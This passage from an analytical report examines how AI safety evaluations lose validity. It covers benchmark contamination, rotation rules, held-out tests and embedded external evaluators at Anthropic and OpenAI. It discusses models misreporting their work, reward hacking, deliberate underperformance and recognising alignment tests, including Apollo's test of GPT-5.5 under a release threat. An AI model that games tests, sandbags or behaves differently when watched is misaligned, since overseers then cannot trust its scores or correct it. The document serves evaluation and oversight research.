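A developer can also drop a test for self-serving reasons, such as trailing a competitor on it. OpenAI published its evidence, so outsiders can at least judge the reasons it gave. It recommended another public benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found rarer and milder contamination, and called for more tests that experts write privately. Private tests are expensive, and outsiders can't easily check them for faults like those in the 138 audited problems.

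### A rotation rule and its blind spot

A fixed rule for retiring benchmarks would leave a developer less freedom to drop a test when the results are embarrassing. Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, proposes such a rule for an index of how much companies and industries could gain from AI. The index adjusts its estimate of what is possible as models improve, so it needs benchmarks that can still register improvement. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 43% to 93% between 2020 and 2024. Barr's rule retires a benchmark when the five best models average more than 90% on it. The old and new benchmarks then run side by side for 90 days to link the two series of scores.

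The rule addresses saturation, whether from real improvement or gaming. It is a proposal for a capability index and would need adapting for use on safety scores. Like the Medicare rule for topped-out measures, it cannot show why scores are high. It also depends only on how high the scores are, so it would retire a test on which the five best models scored 99, 96, 93, 88 and 80, even though that test still separates them quite well.

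SWE-bench Verified shows the opposite error. If faults make 82 of its 500 problems unsolvable, a model that solves all the others scores 83.6%. To reach 90%, it would have to pass at least 32 faulty problems, perhaps by remembering the answers. The rule would therefore have kept a contaminated test in use until contamination was bad enough to push scores over the limit.

Linking a new test's scores to an old test's scale can also carry forward inflation in the old scores. Suppose the leading models average 92 on the old test and 46 on the new one, so the index doubles each new score to put it on the old scale. If the same models would have scored only 80 on a fresh version of the old test, the correct multiplier is about 1.74, and doubling makes every later score about 15% too high. The linked series would look smooth because linking removes the drop that might have revealed the inflation.

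### Giving old models the new test

Developers have an advantage over hospitals and schools because they can keep an exact copy of an old model and give it a new test years later. According to OpenAI, when METR expanded the tasks behind its time-horizon estimates and moved to new testing software, it reported the change and reevaluated models under the new setup. Anthropic likewise retested its older models when it enlarged its automated alignment audit.

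Suppose a developer's last two models misreport their work in 2% and 1% of trials on an old deception test. The developer switches to a harder test and reruns both models, which now misreport in 24% and 15% of trials. If the next model misreports in 9%, the developer can compare it with both predecessors on the same test. With the same number of trials, the new test also distinguishes the two old models much more reliably than the old one did. Rotating tests therefore doesn't have to make results incomparable over time, which was one of the main drawbacks of rotation in public services.

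Running old models on a new test can also expose inflated scores. A model whose training ended before anyone wrote the test cannot have learned it, so it is a clean baseline. If a newer model beats the old model by a wide margin on the old test but only narrowly on the new one, part of its gain on the old test may have come from familiarity with that test, though the tests may also differ in difficulty or content.

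The comparison is fair only if the developer also keeps the tools, instructions and grader the same, and a grader that is itself a model may change. Later models may be trained on material resembling the new test, so their scores may be contaminated even if the first ones weren't. Outsiders can rerun a closed model only while its developer gives them access. These reruns show that developers can keep scores comparable, but nobody has yet used them to measure whether regularly replacing tests keeps scores closer to behavior in real use.

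### Held-out tests

A held-out test is one that the developer never uses for training or for choosing between versions of a model. It works as an audit measure because nobody has adapted the model to it.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED) for an international network of government evaluators, recommends that benchmark builders withhold part of their data. Impartial third parties, including the network's members, could store the data and run the tests. ISED argues that evaluators need to withhold a large share, because a developer can use the published part to generate many similar training examples. How large the share should be is still under debate.

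Withholding a larger share of a benchmark's items also makes a gap between published and withheld scores easier to interpret. Suppose a model passes 90% of the published items in a 500-item benchmark and 83% of the withheld ones. If the builders withheld only 50 items, the standard error of the gap is about 5.5 percentage points, so a 7-point gap could easily be chance. If they withheld half, the standard error falls to about 3 points, and the gap is fairly good evidence of a problem.

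Anthropic needed a test outside its training data in November 2025. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 stated that the company had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. In a correction, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained on a reshuffled mix of the public training and test sets. It replaced a chart of public test scores with results that the ARC Foundation had reported from a semi-private set, which Anthropic had not trained on. Those results provided a usable score even though the public test had been compromised.

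A held-out test loses this protection if a team keeps consulting it. For example, a team might have 50 versions of a system, each able to do 80% of all possible tasks of some kind, though not the same 80%. If the team tries each version on the same 400 held-out tasks and keeps the best, that version will score about 84.5% on average, because it happens to suit those tasks. Running the test again would give the same score, so the team would need new tasks to measure the true 80%. With 1,000 versions, the best score would be around 86.5%. Although none of the tasks entered the training data, information about them influenced the choice of version.

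AI makes it easy to use the same evaluation repeatedly. A person might try a few dozen changes before losing patience, but an agent can try hundreds. *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude* (Martin, 2026) introduces one command that has Claude build an evaluation for an application and another that uses the evaluation to improve the application. Martin warns that raising a score this way "without fooling yourself" is hard.

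Even a test that reports only pass or fail can become unreliable with repeated attempts, because a model that falls short of the standard may pass by luck, like some of the twenty checkpoints in the earlier example. If each version has one chance in nine of passing and the developer submits six, the chance that at least one passes is about half. A developer can limit this risk by deciding in advance how many attempts to allow, or by using new test situations for each attempt.

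Held-out tests guard against memorized answers and this kind of selection. They protect much less against evaluation awareness, because a model may recognize a scenario as a test without having seen it before. When OpenAI asked models to recognize standard safety tests, they did so almost every time. Keeping such tests secret would not by itself make them look more like real work.

### Checking transcripts and combining measures

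Evaluators can also look at how a model earned its score. OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators recommends reviewing samples from every assessment for shortcuts, leaked answers, refusals, faulty tasks and deliberate underperformance. Few remedies have a measured effect, but in METR's review of GPT-5.4, removing successes gained through shortcuts cut the model's estimated time horizon by more than half.

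Transcripts can also make a reassuring result less certain. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release or lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly, so it did not seem to be underperforming on purpose. But Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognized an alignment test in 52% of these samples, and in none of the samples without the threat. Reading transcripts works only while models write down what they are thinking. OpenAI's playbook also leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment in general.

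OpenAI now combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, deployment simulation, and auditors who try to provoke misbehavior. This resembles Meyer and Gupta's advice to use several uncorrelated indicators, and it should make perverse learning on any one test easier to notice. But if the same model grades several of the tests and misses a certain kind of deception, all of those scores will be wrong in the same direction. Tracking gaps between tests and production, as Hsu and Arnesen describe, could eventually show whether the combination works.

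### Evaluators inside the company

Suppression needs a different remedy, because a developer can leave a bad result out of its reports no matter how good the test is. Outside evaluators used to receive a nearly finished model for a few days. Ivanov notes in a forum post about Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo Research could not properly assess the model's alignment, partly because the model was so aware of being tested. Apollo had received its two versions of the model on January 24 and 26, 2026.

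Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external tests run close to release miss important risks. Misaligned models could do harm inside the company long before release, and safety also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which nobody can assess by testing the model alone. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

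Anthropic went furthest toward this on October 15, 2026, when it announced employee-like access for six METR staff in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto them. The arrangement builds on METR's earlier review of an unredacted company report on Claude Opus 4.6. In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited publication rights.

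OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also pledged employee-level access in September. But OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, set narrower terms for four organizations: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but agrees that the terms fall short of the pledge.

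| Evaluator and developer | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like, for six people | METR publishes; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Independent, though OpenAI can redact confidential information |
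| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site with a few models and selected internal tests | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and some to the public |

Transluce's assignment bears most directly on validity because Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting credit through a shortcut). OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Readers will then know roughly where the gaps in its access are, which they can't learn from a system card. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, unlike the auditors in Gujarat before the reform, though OpenAI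 covers computing costs.

Transluce cannot publish results for internal-only models, so its published results will leave out any model that OpenAI withholds because it behaves badly. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does receive the unredacted results. Wells Fargo's directors lacked full figures on dismissals, so the committee's access is a useful safeguard, but it depends on the committee acting on what it reads.

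Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The restriction keeps mistakes and rumors out of a public report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the soft information that an on-site evaluator is best placed to collect.

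### Can evaluators choose their own measures?

An evaluator who only repeats the developer's tests will probably miss the same problems those tests miss. At OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments, including for failures that the company's tests and monitors missed, but only within one training run and the access OpenAI agrees to. Transluce mainly reviews tests that OpenAI wrote, though it can also use some of its own tools and tests on the available models. METR's broader access at Anthropic should make it easier to notice which measures are missing.

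Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. Apollo's pilot with OpenAI covers four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo can do its own testing, so OpenAI does not control all the evidence. However, a serious problem could fall outside the four claims, so Van Thiel and Leeuw's warning about overseers who learn only what they thought to ask also applies to evaluators.

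Evaluators who work with several developers might notice patterns that no single company can see. Behn and colleagues found the bias in German banks' risk models by pooling data, whereas supervisors had examined one model at a time. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and could make similar comparisons if its agreements permit.

Outside tests can also lose validity if a developer fixes only the failures an evaluator described and the evaluator then tests the same situations again. Evaluators who choose their own measures can introduce new ones. Outsiders caught the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic's own tests had missed, which is some evidence that they extend a developer's coverage. The embedded programs are too new to show whether continuous access also keeps internal scores valid.

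### The pledge to use outside auditors

According to Anthropic, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own procedures could approve a process built around an invalid safety score. To detect the invalid score, the auditor would need data on how the model behaves in real use and permission to compare that data with the score.
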